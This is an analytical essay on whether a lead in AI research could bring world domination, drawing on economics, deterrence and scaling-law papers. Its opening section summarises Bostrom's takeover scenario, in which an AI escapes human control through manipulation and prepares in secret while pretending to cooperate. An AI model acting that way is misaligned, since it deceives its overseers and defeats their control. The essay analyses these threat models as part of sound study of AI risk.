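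### Skills that produce other skills

Bostrom takes up the question of power more directly. Katja Grace summarises his argument in *Superintelligence 8*, the next post in her reading group on his book. He names six "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI that wanted to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, with which it could make itself more intelligent;
- strategising, for reaching distant goals against opposition;
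- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure;
- technology research, for weapons, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. A modest lead over the nearest rival is far below that standard.

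An AI would not need all six superpowers at the start. One that was excellent at AI research but poor at dealing with people could use its research skill to give itself social skills. In Bostrom's takeover story, once the AI passes the crossover and does most of the work of improving itself, it acquires whatever superpowers it lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and later carries out its plan in the open. The other abilities can also lead back to AI research, since a good hacker could steal computers and a very persuasive AI could recruit human researchers.

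On this argument, AI research has a special place among open-ended domains, but its benefits are still limited by the ceilings in other domains. Research skill can only raise an AI's persuasion to the best possible level. If people are already close to that level, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the AI would be about as persuasive as a talented person. So a lead in AI research matters most if several other domains also have room for improvement.

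The list rests on the belief that intelligence brings power. Bostrom (2009) wrote in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected, in a review that Grace quotes, that our ancestors' brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

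A participant in the reading group proposed that people became powerful through their ability to store and pass on knowledge. Another pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as ours but few of our abilities. Someone replied that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The history suggests that intelligence above some threshold let people accumulate knowledge, and that most of their power came with that accumulation. This partly favors a leading developer, since copies of an AI can share what they learn much faster than people can. But a more intelligent system would still need time to turn its advantage into power, and rivals could use that time.

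### One capability past a threshold

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that an AI with only the abilities needed to take over the world would be as dangerous as a superintelligence, even if it were mediocre at everything else. Superintelligence matters because we assume that it could take over, and attention to it can hide this simpler danger. Sotala calls the abilities needed for a takeover *crucial capabilities*. His examples are social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and he expects that others exist. In the abstract of *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the chapter that his post introduces, he adds that these capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow present-day AI and full superintelligence.

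Sotala's argument weakens a common objection, that there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could pass us. An AI has to exceed us only in the abilities that matter for the outcome. It also has less need to convert one skill into others, as Bostrom describes, since one crucial capability might be enough.

How capable an attacker has to be depends on the opposition. In biological warfare, for example, it depends on the world's defences against disease. For some kinds of harm the threshold is already very low, since anyone with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

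The nuclear example also shows a limit of the argument, since several states could kill hundreds of millions of people but none of them rules the world. Sotala calls an advantage *major* if it is enough to threaten a catastrophe, which he defines as ten million deaths or more, and reserves Bostrom's term *decisive* for an advantage that is enough for world domination. Two of his three examples, biological and cyber attack, lead more easily to a major advantage than to a decisive one, because destroying things does not make the survivors obey.

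One of his scenarios does end in domination, and it starts from skill in strategy. Google begins to follow an AI's advice on products and plans. The advice is good, so the company grows more powerful and follows more of it. Eventually code that the AI wrote, which nobody else can easily understand, sabotages other companies' AI projects, and Google becomes the dominant power in the world. The scenario depends on governments tolerating the company's growth for a long time and on rivals with good AI of their own failing to find the sabotage.

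### The lead as a weapon

A lead might also produce a weapon directly, without the holder first gaining wealth or political influence. Jim Mitre, a vice president of the research organisation RAND, raised this possibility in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, lists "wonder weapons" first among the problems posed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. His example is a system so good at finding and using weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to strike back in the same way.

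On its own, such a strike would not meet the last part of that definition, because disabling an enemy's cyber forces would leave its missile submarines at sea. Mitre claims that a wonder weapon could upset the military balance in important regions and speed up the race for AI, which is far less than world domination. For the strike in his example to give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage, it would also have to disable the systems that control nuclear weapons, or the attacker would need another weapon to protect it from nuclear attack.

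Mitre also told the senators that, in the history of military innovation, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. In recorded remarks published with the testimony, Mitre advised the government to look for possible pathways to a wonder weapon by letting military users experiment with advanced AI. This advice makes sense if nobody yet knows of such a pathway.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, says in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that AI gives whoever has it first a "significant but perishable" advantage in cyber operations. He thinks this is true whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in the long run. A perishable advantage gives its holder a reason to use it early, and rivals who expect this have a reason to act even earlier.

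### The argument in four premises

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a critical review of Bostrom's book, breaks his case into numbered premises. One of them goes directly from the existence of a superintelligence to the claim that some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Several assumptions are packed into this, and the same assumptions apply to a leader in a single open-ended domain. Written out, they are:

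1. The domain has headroom, so the leader can keep improving after other domains have saturated.
2. Rivals cannot copy the lead in time.
3. The lead converts into other kinds of power, such as wealth, weapons or influence.
4. The holder acts before rivals respond.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. For example, a perfect tic-tac-toe machine has no headroom, so its owner gains nothing from further research. Yudkowsky's idea of rich domains and Sotala's argument about prediction both support the premise about headroom. That premise is probably the safest of the four for research and engineering, because it requires only that these fields are far from finished.

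Engelbart's mouse spread across the world, but others could copy it, so his group gained no lasting advantage. Hanson lists conditions that keep competitors close together, including leaks of information, shared standards, and firms that need one another's products. He thinks information leaked much more easily during the rise of farming and industry than when our form of life displaced all others, which kept the gaps between competitors smaller. Yudkowsky answers with three possible situations. Progress may be so smooth that no one dominates even if nobody shares. It may be steeper, so that one competitor pulls ahead unless competitors share. Or there may be sudden jumps that leave one competitor able to take over whatever the others have shared. He believed that AI belongs among the steeper cases, but he had no measurement to show it.

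In *2028* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic applies a version of this argument to states. It says the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a 12-to-24-month lead over China. More computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better methods, and AI that does its own research would speed up this cycle. The company expects a lead in AI to also widen leads in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. It wants tighter export controls on chips, and action against rivals who train their models on the output of American ones. If the lead needs this protection, it is not safe from copying on its own. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that these policies would slow. Despite its case for a lead, the company rejects the idea of a race with a finish line, and says a country with slightly weaker AI could still gain the advantage by adopting it faster.

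A lead in chess could still grow, and rivals would need years to match it if the leading programs were secret, but it gives almost no power outside the game. Bostrom argues that a lead can bring wider power when the skill produces other skills, and Mitre argues that it can do so through a weapon it makes possible. Sotala argues the same for capabilities that are dangerous in themselves.

Grace's reading group argued about whether rivals would respond in time. One member imagined an AI that was superhuman only at trading shares, and feared that its owner could collect trillions of dollars and then buy research and influence. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let one trader become so dominant, and that people would then have to buy shares in person, on paper. If that is right, the owner could turn the lead into wealth and influence only until other people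 noticed it. The holder of a lead may also choose not to act on it, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly.

Yudkowsky expects an AI that has a decisive lead and does not share human values to take over, because it would value control of everything far more than any profit from trade (1,000 against 10 in his illustration). Sotala considers two AIs that could each win if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has a reason to act early, even with poor chances, if it thinks they will only get worse. Acting early makes it more likely that one of them moves before its rivals respond, but also that the attempt fails.

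Hanson partly agreed. He wrote that a group could gain enormous wealth if it made the last breakthrough in copying human minds when computers were already much cheaper than workers. A group that believed it was in a total war, he added, could turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. But he thought that talk of total war could cause one, and that governments have a long record of overestimating the benefits of being first.

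Because all four premises have to hold for the same lead, moderate doubts about each add up. If each has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24%. Sotala would reply that there are several routes to catastrophe and any one is enough. Three independent routes with a 24% chance each would give a 56% chance that at least one works. These numbers are illustrations, and real routes are not independent. A state that can still launch its nuclear missiles after a cyber attack can probably also launch them at a rival that is winning by wealth or persuasion, so the same defence may block several routes.

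## The view that a lead in one domain is not enough

Some writers accept that research, engineering and strategy leave plenty of room to improve, and that a leader could stay ahead in one of them for years, but deny that such a lead would let it dominate its rivals. They argue mainly that better thinking achieves little without factories, energy and people to act on it, that followers can copy much of what a leader works out, and that rivals who feel threatened can protect themselves or attack.

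### Why more intelligence runs into other limits

A baseball batter with an infinitely good brain would still miss some balls, because some are out of reach or too fast. The neuroscientist Körding and the labour economist Marinescu use this example in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* to explain why they expect AI to change the economy less than many AI researchers do. The batter's brain and body are *complements*, meaning that each is of little use without the other, so the scarcer one limits the result.

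This claim differs from the claim that most activities have low ceilings. Naval engineers might keep finding better submarine designs for centuries, but a country with a single dry dock can still build only one submarine at a time.

Economists often describe how inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aP^r + (1 − a)I^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, and P is physical capability, such as machines, buildings and the people who do physical work. I is intelligence, which here means all the work people or computers could do remotely. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much P counts compared with I. The exponent r, which is below 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are complements if r is below 0 and substitutes if r is between 0 and 1, in which case plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The name comes from the elasticity of substitution,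 1/(1 − r), which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change and is the same at every level of output.

If a = 0.5, P = 1 and I = 1, then Y = 1. If I rises to 10 and r = −1, the bracket is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so Y is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. Raising I further shrinks the second term towards zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so Y can never exceed 1/0.5, or 2. If r = 0.5, the same tenfold increase raises Y to (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.16)², or about 4.33, and Y has no upper limit as I rises.

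| Intelligence (I) | Output if r = −1 | Output if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Rising without limit | Approaches 2 | Rises without limit |

Suppose a leader has I = 100, a follower has I = 10, and both have P = 1. If r = 0.5, the leader produces seven times as much as the follower. If r = −1, it produces only 9% more. With r = −1, a follower with I = 5 and P = 2 would produce 2.86, more than the leader could produce with unlimited intelligence. So if the inputs are complements, a country with fairly good AI can outproduce one with excellent AI and half as many factories.

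### How much extra intelligence could add

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a model of the whole economy around this function. They argue that P and I are complements and that P grows much more slowly. The price of getting AI to do a given task halves about every six months, while the capital that American businesses use grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, and the average price of an industrial robot took thirty years to fall from more than $100,000 to about $20,000. With P almost fixed, each addition of intelligence raises output by less than the one before, and the gains eventually stop. They call this intelligence saturation.

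Nobody has measured the two numbers that determine how soon this happens. Kording and Marinescu set r at −0.67, borrowed from estimates of how easily machines and workers replace each other in American manufacturing, and set a at 0.2 for illustration. With these values, multiplying I by ten multiplies output by 4.4, and the limit is about 11 times the starting output. An economy growing at 2% a year would need about 120 years to grow that much. If a were 0.5 instead, the limit would be 2.8 times the starting output. In this model, intelligence alone cannot produce infinite growth, but a leader could still become much richer than its rivals before it reaches the limit.

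Their evidence that returns to intelligence diminish comes from several fields. Among the top 3% of earners in one study, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise. The psychologist Lewis Terman used IQ tests to select very high-scoring children and followed their careers, but the tests rejected two future Nobel prize winners. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that US research productivity falls by 8 to 10% a year, because the number of researchers keeps rising while growth does not. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth in its best years, the 1990s and 2000s, although computers were improving enormously. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time.

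All of this evidence fits their model, but most of it has other explanations. Luck and ambition could separate the very rich from the well paid, and a childhood IQ test is an imperfect measure of scientific talent. Research productivity could be falling because the easy discoveries are gone, which is a matter of headroom, rather than because laboratories lack equipment. The chatbot results come from much weaker systems than today's, and the workers may still have been learning to use them. Computers are the strongest evidence for the model, because everyone had far more computing power but total output grew only a little faster.

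### Weak links

The economy has many more than two inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, divide it into tasks such as planting seed or fitting a windscreen, and assume that every task is essential. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. If machines did unlimited amounts of every task but one, total output still could not exceed the output of the remaining task. They call a task that limits output in this way a *weak link*.

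They calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely good at some of the tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%, and if σ is 0.5, by about 2%. With σ at 0.3, AI that became infinitely good at all the cognitive work that now earns a third of national income would raise output by about 19%. If it did the same for 95% of the economy, output would be only 3.6 times as large.

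Kording and Marinescu give physical work a weight of 0.2, which leaves 80% of the economy to intelligence, and their r of −0.67 corresponds to a σ of 0.6. With these values, the same formula gives their limit of 11. The difference between a gain of 19% and an elevenfold gain comes entirely from the assumed values of s and σ, which are both hard to know for an economy full of AI. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI company leaders about growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks.

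Jones and Tonetti also let the set of automated tasks grow, with automation leading to new ideas that lead to more automation. They run this model at two rates of machine improvement. They estimate that in American business as a whole, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If that gap continues, income per person in 2060 will be only 13% above its present trend. In the computer industry, the gap is at least 9.5 points. If all machines improve at that rate, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

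These figures depend on a history of which tasks machines took over and when, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They call the measurement "heroic" and the draft, dated March 2026, preliminary. If the real pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate for business as a whole falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reports that Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario produces 13% growth by 2040, but expects at least 30% on the view that automation will come earlier than they assume.

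Weak links may only delay the leader's gains. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth could speed up once machines do the great majority of tasks. But a delay could decide a contest, because it gives rivals time to catch up.

### How followers copy a leader

One way to catch up is to read other developers' published research. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin points out that Chinese AI developers usually publish detailed papers with each major model. Many of their models are also open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and adapt them. Graylin gives the example of Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, which presented a model as its own work but had adapted it from a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5.

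Knowledge also moves when researchers change jobs, because they can tell their new employer which methods worked and, just as usefully, which failed. This works best for ideas that one person can hold, and much less well for know-how spread across many employees, as at Zeiss.

Theft can transfer a whole model at once. The trained parameters are a computer file, so a thief who copies it gets the result of months of training for almost nothing. Graylin argues that such things are much harder to guard than the uranium for a bomb. He mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and the accidental leak of the source code of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Neither is an example of the theft of a leading model, because using a model does not reveal its parameters, and the tool's source code does not contain the model.

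A follower can learn from a strong model without stealing it. In *distillation*, the follower asks the model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, so it doesn't have to work out how to produce good answers from scratch. Graylin says that most or all AI laboratories do this, both with their own models and with other companies'. He doubts that it explains China's progress, since researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's papers on AI, though a count of papers cannot show where the most important ideas came from. If Graylin is right, China would still catch up even if American companies prevented all distillation.

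Secrecy would make copying harder. If a laboratory used its best system only for its own research, rivals could not train on the system's answers or download its weights, although staff could still leave and spies could still get in. The argument from copying is therefore stronger for products that companies sell than for a lead in AI research that a company keeps to itself.

Graylin also points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but a leader whose AI improved quickly might need much less time.

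### Using AI well and being first

A lead in making AI also has to become a lead in using it. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre say that the United States and China are in at least five races at once. Four are to invent better AI, to bring it into the armed forces, to bring it into the economy, and to supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in invention and a weaker position elsewhere. As the best models become easier to get, they argue, being first may matter less than using AI effectively.

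In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl argues that a lead in one part of the contest does not automatically bring a lead in the others. American companies make the most capable models and control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, while Chinese companies control about 10%. But the best Chinese models are already almost as good as the best American ones for routine jobs, such as translating documents or answering customers. China could also lead in selling cheap AI abroad and in putting it into machines and factories. Kahl therefore expects two AI powers, each strong in different areas, and no clear winner.

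Graylin's military example shows how slow adoption can cancel a lead. He says that approving an AI model for secret military work in the United States can take more than a year, and cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. If American developers are six months ahead of China's, but the American armed forces need 18 months to approve a model and China's need six, the Americans will be using a model that is 18 months old. The Chinese will be using one as good as the best American model of a year ago, so China's forces will have the better AI.

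In this example, the leader's approval takes a year longer than its rival's, so it would need a lead of more than a year to stay ahead. Slower adoption can therefore outweigh a lead of a few months, which is the size of most current estimates of the American lead. Adoption would matter less if the lead were several years, or if only a few people needed to use the capability. A car industry has to retrain thousands of workers before it benefits from AI, but one small team could use an AI that designs a new weapon or breaks into enemy computers.

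Other sceptics of decisive advantage accept that AI is very important. One of them, Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, wants the United States to build more power stations, revive its manufacturing, and help companies and workers use AI.

### How rivals can respond

Rivals can respond as a leader gets stronger. They can hide likely targets, for example by keeping missile submarines at sea and moving missiles on lorries. They can harden their defences by repairing flaws in their software, cutting important systems off from the internet, and training staff to run power stations by hand. They can deter the leader by threatening to hit back. And they can strike first, as Israel did in 1981 when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor because it feared that Iraq would build a nuclear bomb. AI data centres are hard to hide from such an attack because they are large, need a lot of electricity and cannot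 move.

Disarming a nuclear power reliably enough to overcome deterrence is very hard. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a 90% chance, the attacker would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each missile. Even then, most leaders would not take the risk, since a single missile could destroy a city.

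Graylin makes a similar argument about superintelligence. He writes that the leader's advantage could vanish within weeks or months unless the leader were willing to use the superintelligence, untested, in an all-out surprise attack on China. If it did, China's response would devastate both sides, and he thinks this is why nobody has used nuclear weapons in war for more than 80 years. He calls the response inevitable, but it depends on enough of China's weapons surviving, and a decisive advantage would prevent that.

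Only a few states have nuclear weapons, so most countries could not use them to deter a leader unless an ally did it for them. Nuclear deterrence is still an obstacle to world domination, because the leader would have to overcome the nuclear powers too. But the threat of nuclear war is much less believable as a response to slow decline. A government might launch its missiles if an enemy were destroying its army, but it would be very unlikely to do so because a rival's economy was growing by 10% a year. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 despite having thousands of nuclear warheads.

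In an essay published by the Greek council on international relations CFIR, Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment and the Greek strategist Athanasios Platias argue that neither Sputnik, the first satellite, nor the Apollo landings decided the Cold War. They attribute the United States' victory to a political and economic system that kept producing new advantages after the old ones had stopped mattering.

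They think the United States is now forgetting this. They compare its AI strategy to planting a single crop, which gives the highest yield in good conditions but can fail completely when conditions change. China is investing in batteries, shipbuilding, robotics, energy and biotechnology as well as AI, so failure in one area would not ruin its whole strategy. Levite and Platias do not claim China's approach is better, and they list its risks, including waste, overcapacity and political rigidity. But they warn that the greatest danger for the United States is mistaking a lead in one domain for a strategy that can sustain it through a long contest. Even a formidable American lead would only give China more reason to counter it.

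The comparison with a single crop is imperfect because better AI could help a country make better batteries, ships and medicines, while wheat does not help a farmer grow potatoes. Putting most of the money into AI is therefore partly an investment in other industries. Levite and Platias answer that digital and physical power run "on different clocks". AI may help design a better submarine, but a country still needs a shipyard to make it, and the industries that turn technology into power take decades to build.

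### When the leader can enlarge the scarce input

Levite and Platias's answer depends on how quickly physical capability can grow, as does the limit on output in the production function. With r = −1 and a = 0.5, output cannot exceed 2 × P. For a leader with I = 10 and P = 1, doubling intelligence raises output from 1.82 to 1.90, while doubling physical capability raises it to 3.33. A leader with plenty of intelligence would therefore gain most by using it to get more physical capability.

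One reader of Körding and Marinescu's article objected that if AI could design robots and the factories that make them, it could quickly gain very great power over the physical world, which the model seems to ignore. This is a fair objection to the basic model, which keeps physical capability fixed while intelligence grows. Körding and Marinescu do accept, however, that AI could also turn physical tasks into virtual ones. For example, an engineer who can simulate a car crash accurately needs to wreck fewer cars. In the equation, such changes raise r and weaken the limit.

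The outcome of a contest depends on how long this takes. Körding and Marinescu report that American manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take an average of 25.6 months to complete. Suppose each round of construction takes that long and doubles a country's physical capability, a very generous assumption. A tenfold increase would need a little over three doublings, or about seven years. AI might shorten each round by planning better and running machines around the clock, but concrete still has to set, and new mines and power lines often need permits. Unless the leader can build far faster than this, its rivals have years to copy its designs and expand their own factories. Computing power may limit AI research in a similar way.

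The argument from complements is therefore good evidence that a lead would not bring overwhelming wealth very quickly, but much weaker evidence that it never would. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a leader that automated its last weak links first could eventually grow explosively while its rivals were still short of workers.

### Why total output can be the wrong measure

All these limits concern how much a leader can produce, but a leader might gain more by reducing what a rival can do. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers, because breaking a single link can do great harm. His example is an AI with superhuman skill in software engineering, which someone could use to hack the financial system or a virus laboratory.

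The production function gives the same result. With P = I = 1, the rival's output is 1. If an attacker disables 90% of the rival's physical capability, output falls to 0.43 when r = 0.5 and to 0.18 when r = −1. So the stronger the complementarity between inputs, the less a leader gains from extra intelligence and the more it can hurt a rival by attacking one input. A country whose electricity fails for a month cannot make up for it with more software. Such an attack doesn't require a larger economy or time to build new factories.

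Like Mitre's cyber strike, though, such an attack would be decisive only if it also stopped the rival from hitting back.

The calculation about the 100 missiles assumed that each missile survives or fails independently, and a very capable AI could undermine it. If all 100 depend on the same communication system, one flaw in that system could disable them together. An attacker who found such a flaw and was 90% sure of exploiting it successfully would have about the same chance of complete success as one who was 99.9% sure of destroying each missile separately. A narrow lead in finding software flaws might then matter more than a large economic lead.

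Deterrence therefore depends on having no such common point of failure. Nuclear states can use several separate systems, keep some of them simple and off any network, and give submarine crews orders to follow if they lose contact with the government. They can also use AI to search their own systems for flaws. A rival a few months behind the leader would probably find most of the same flaws a few months later. Until then, it would be exposed and could not be sure whether the leader had already found one.

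## How the choice of measure decides whether a gap closes

Graylin expects followers to stay close behind the leader in AI, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a leader could pull away. Measurements can seem to support either side, because the same two systems may converge on one score and diverge on another. A *bounded measure*, such as the percentage of tasks solved, has a maximum score, while an *unbounded measure*, such as the length of the longest task completed, has none. Two papers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) show mathematically how a gap changes on each kind of measure.

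### A gap that opens and then closes

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) imagine two language model developers. The follower spends $1,000 on training a model every year. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every possible next token a probability. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next and ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better. A loss of 1.7 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 18%, since e^(−1.7) is 0.18. Loss depends on compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training:

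L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

Gundlach and colleagues take A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7 from earlier experiments. L₀ is the irreducible error, like the term p(1 − p) in the Brier score, and remains however much compute a developer uses. Because α is small, halving the rest of the loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or almost 90, times as much compute.

Both developers benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. The follower's effective compute therefore grows by a factor g = 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The leader's also grows with its spending, by a factor G = 3.92 × 3.57 = 14.0. If K is the part of the loss that can still shrink at the start, which is 0.85 for a $1,000 training run, the gap after t years is

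gap = K × (g^(−αt) − G^(−αt))

L₀ has cancelled out, because neither developer can reduce it.

| Years | Leader's compute as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.39 | 2.26 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | about 340,000 | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 20 | about 110 billion | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.01 |

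The leader's loss falls faster at first, so the gap opens. Soon the leader has little left to remove, while the follower still has plenty, and the follower's loss then falls by more each year. The gap is widest at the moment when both losses are falling at the same speed, which is when

ln g × g^(−αt) = ln G × G^(−αt)

Moving the powers to one side gives (G/g)^(αt) = ln G / ln g. Taking logarithms gives the time of the peak:

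t = ln(ln G / ln g) / (α × ln(G/g))

Here ln G is 2.64 and ln g is 1.37, so their ratio is 1.93, whose logarithm is 0.658. The growth in the leader's spending, G/g, is 3.57, and its logarithm is 1.27. The peak therefore comes after 0.658 / (0.155 × 1.27), or about 3.3 years.

The formula for when the gap peaks does not include the starting budget. Time is measured from the year when the follower's budget was the most that anyone spent. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 in 2019 for roughly $25,000 to $50,000, so a developer that still spends that much should have been furthest behind in the early 2020s. The exponent α matters much more. With an older estimate of 0.057, the same growth rates put the peak at about nine years.

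Most people pay to run models and never train one, and in the MIT calculation they catch up even sooner. Prices have fallen so fast that the same price per token runs a model about nine times larger each year. Developers normally use 81 times the compute to train a model nine times larger. With better algorithms included, the effective training compute behind the follower's model grows more than 200-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's, until the follower is running the best existing model. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this counts some of the algorithmic progress twice. The calculation also assumes that someone sells or releases the best model, which a leader trying to keep its advantage might not do.

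### What a small gap in loss can hide

Even a gap of 0.01 in loss can matter. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how many tokens of real text two models would have to predict before an ideal judge could decide which was better, with a 5% risk of error. On average, the number is 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. The judge needs 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 220 after 20 years, which is still less than a page.

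Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, and some important abilities affect very few tokens. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of ordinary writing, so a model that learns it lowers its loss only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues accept that tiny differences in loss may correspond to large differences in ability, particularly when a competitor looks for situations that its opponent does not know. They are also unsure whether their result holds for models that learn by trial and error or from text that other models wrote, since these models no longer only imitate people.

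The paper's data on real models are mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model overall and the best one in a fixed price range closed quickly. When models were grouped by size instead, which is a rough guide to training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow.

### Meek and mighty measures

The follow-up paper, by several of the same researchers, asks which other scores behave like loss. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, treat a score as a smooth function P(C) that never falls as compute rises. They call it *meek* if, for any growth factors G > g > 1 and any starting compute C₀,

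P(G^t × C₀) − P(g^t × C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

On a *meek* measure, an actor whose compute grows exponentially faster than a rival's ends up with no lasting advantage. All other measures of this kind are called *mighty*, and on these the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

Their first theorem is that every bounded measure is meek. The follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, but it still grows without limit, so the follower's score eventually passes any level below the maximum. The leader's score approaches the same maximum, so the gap between them approaches zero. The theorem covers every test marked from 0 to 100%, loss (with its sign reversed, so that higher is better) and perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested using it to track progress, as thezvi reports in *AI #197*. If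 the MIT assumptions hold, a chart of that kind will eventually show rivals converging, even if the abilities people care about do not converge.

For unbounded measures, the theorem sets a dividing line at ln ln C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. If the score's growth is regular enough, it is meek exactly when

P(C) / ln ln C → 0 as C → ∞

The logarithm of the leader's compute is t × ln G + ln C₀, and the follower's is t × ln g + ln C₀. With the growth rates above, the difference between them increases by 1.27 every year, so a score that rises in proportion to ln C is mighty. Their ratio, however, approaches ln G / ln g, or 1.93. If the score is ln ln C, the leader's advantage therefore approaches ln 1.93, or 0.66, and never closes. If the score grows more slowly than ln ln C, the gap shrinks to zero, even when the score has no maximum, as with the square root of ln ln C.

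Such scores matter little in practice because they grow so slowly. For a training run of 10^26 operations, ln ln C is about 4.1, and raising it by 1 would take a run of about 10^71 operations. A score that has no maximum and visibly rises from one year to the next is therefore almost certainly mighty.

A third theorem shows that the same scores are meek if the two budgets grow as powers of time, such as t² and t³, instead of exponentially. The gap then closes more slowly.

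The theorems classify scores rather than abilities, and anyone can turn a bounded score into an unbounded one. If a system solves a share s of its problems, s cannot exceed 1, but −log₁₀(1 − s) can grow without limit. It is 2 when s is 99% and 3 when s is 99.9%. Fogelson and colleagues therefore think an analyst must first decide what the user values. They describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so a better system hardly helps once the current one is nearly always right. The other wants to leave the system alone for as long as possible and benefits from every improvement.

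A bounded measure may also have a maximum so far away that nobody comes near it for decades. The share of curable diseases that medicine can cure has a maximum of 100%, and in theory every country's research will reach it. But the gap between two countries could still behave like a gap on an unbounded measure throughout this century.

### One ability, two scores

In games, a player's *Bradley–Terry strength* works like a number of lottery tickets, and the player's chance of winning is their share of the two players' combined tickets. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength on a particular scale. Suppose the leader has 100 tickets, the follower 10 and a human opponent 1. The leader beats the human 99.0% of the time and the follower does so 90.9% of the time. If both AI systems become a hundred times stronger, they win 99.99% and 99.9% of the time. The gap in win rate shrinks from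 eight percentage points to less than 0.1, although the leader still has ten times the follower's strength.

This convergence occurs in games against a third party that does not improve. When the two systems play each other, the leader still wins 10 games out of 11. If its strength keeps growing faster than the follower's, it will eventually win nearly every game, unless perfect play leads to a draw, as many people believe it does in chess. A country whose AI has caught up with the leader's at beating humans may therefore still lose to the leader.

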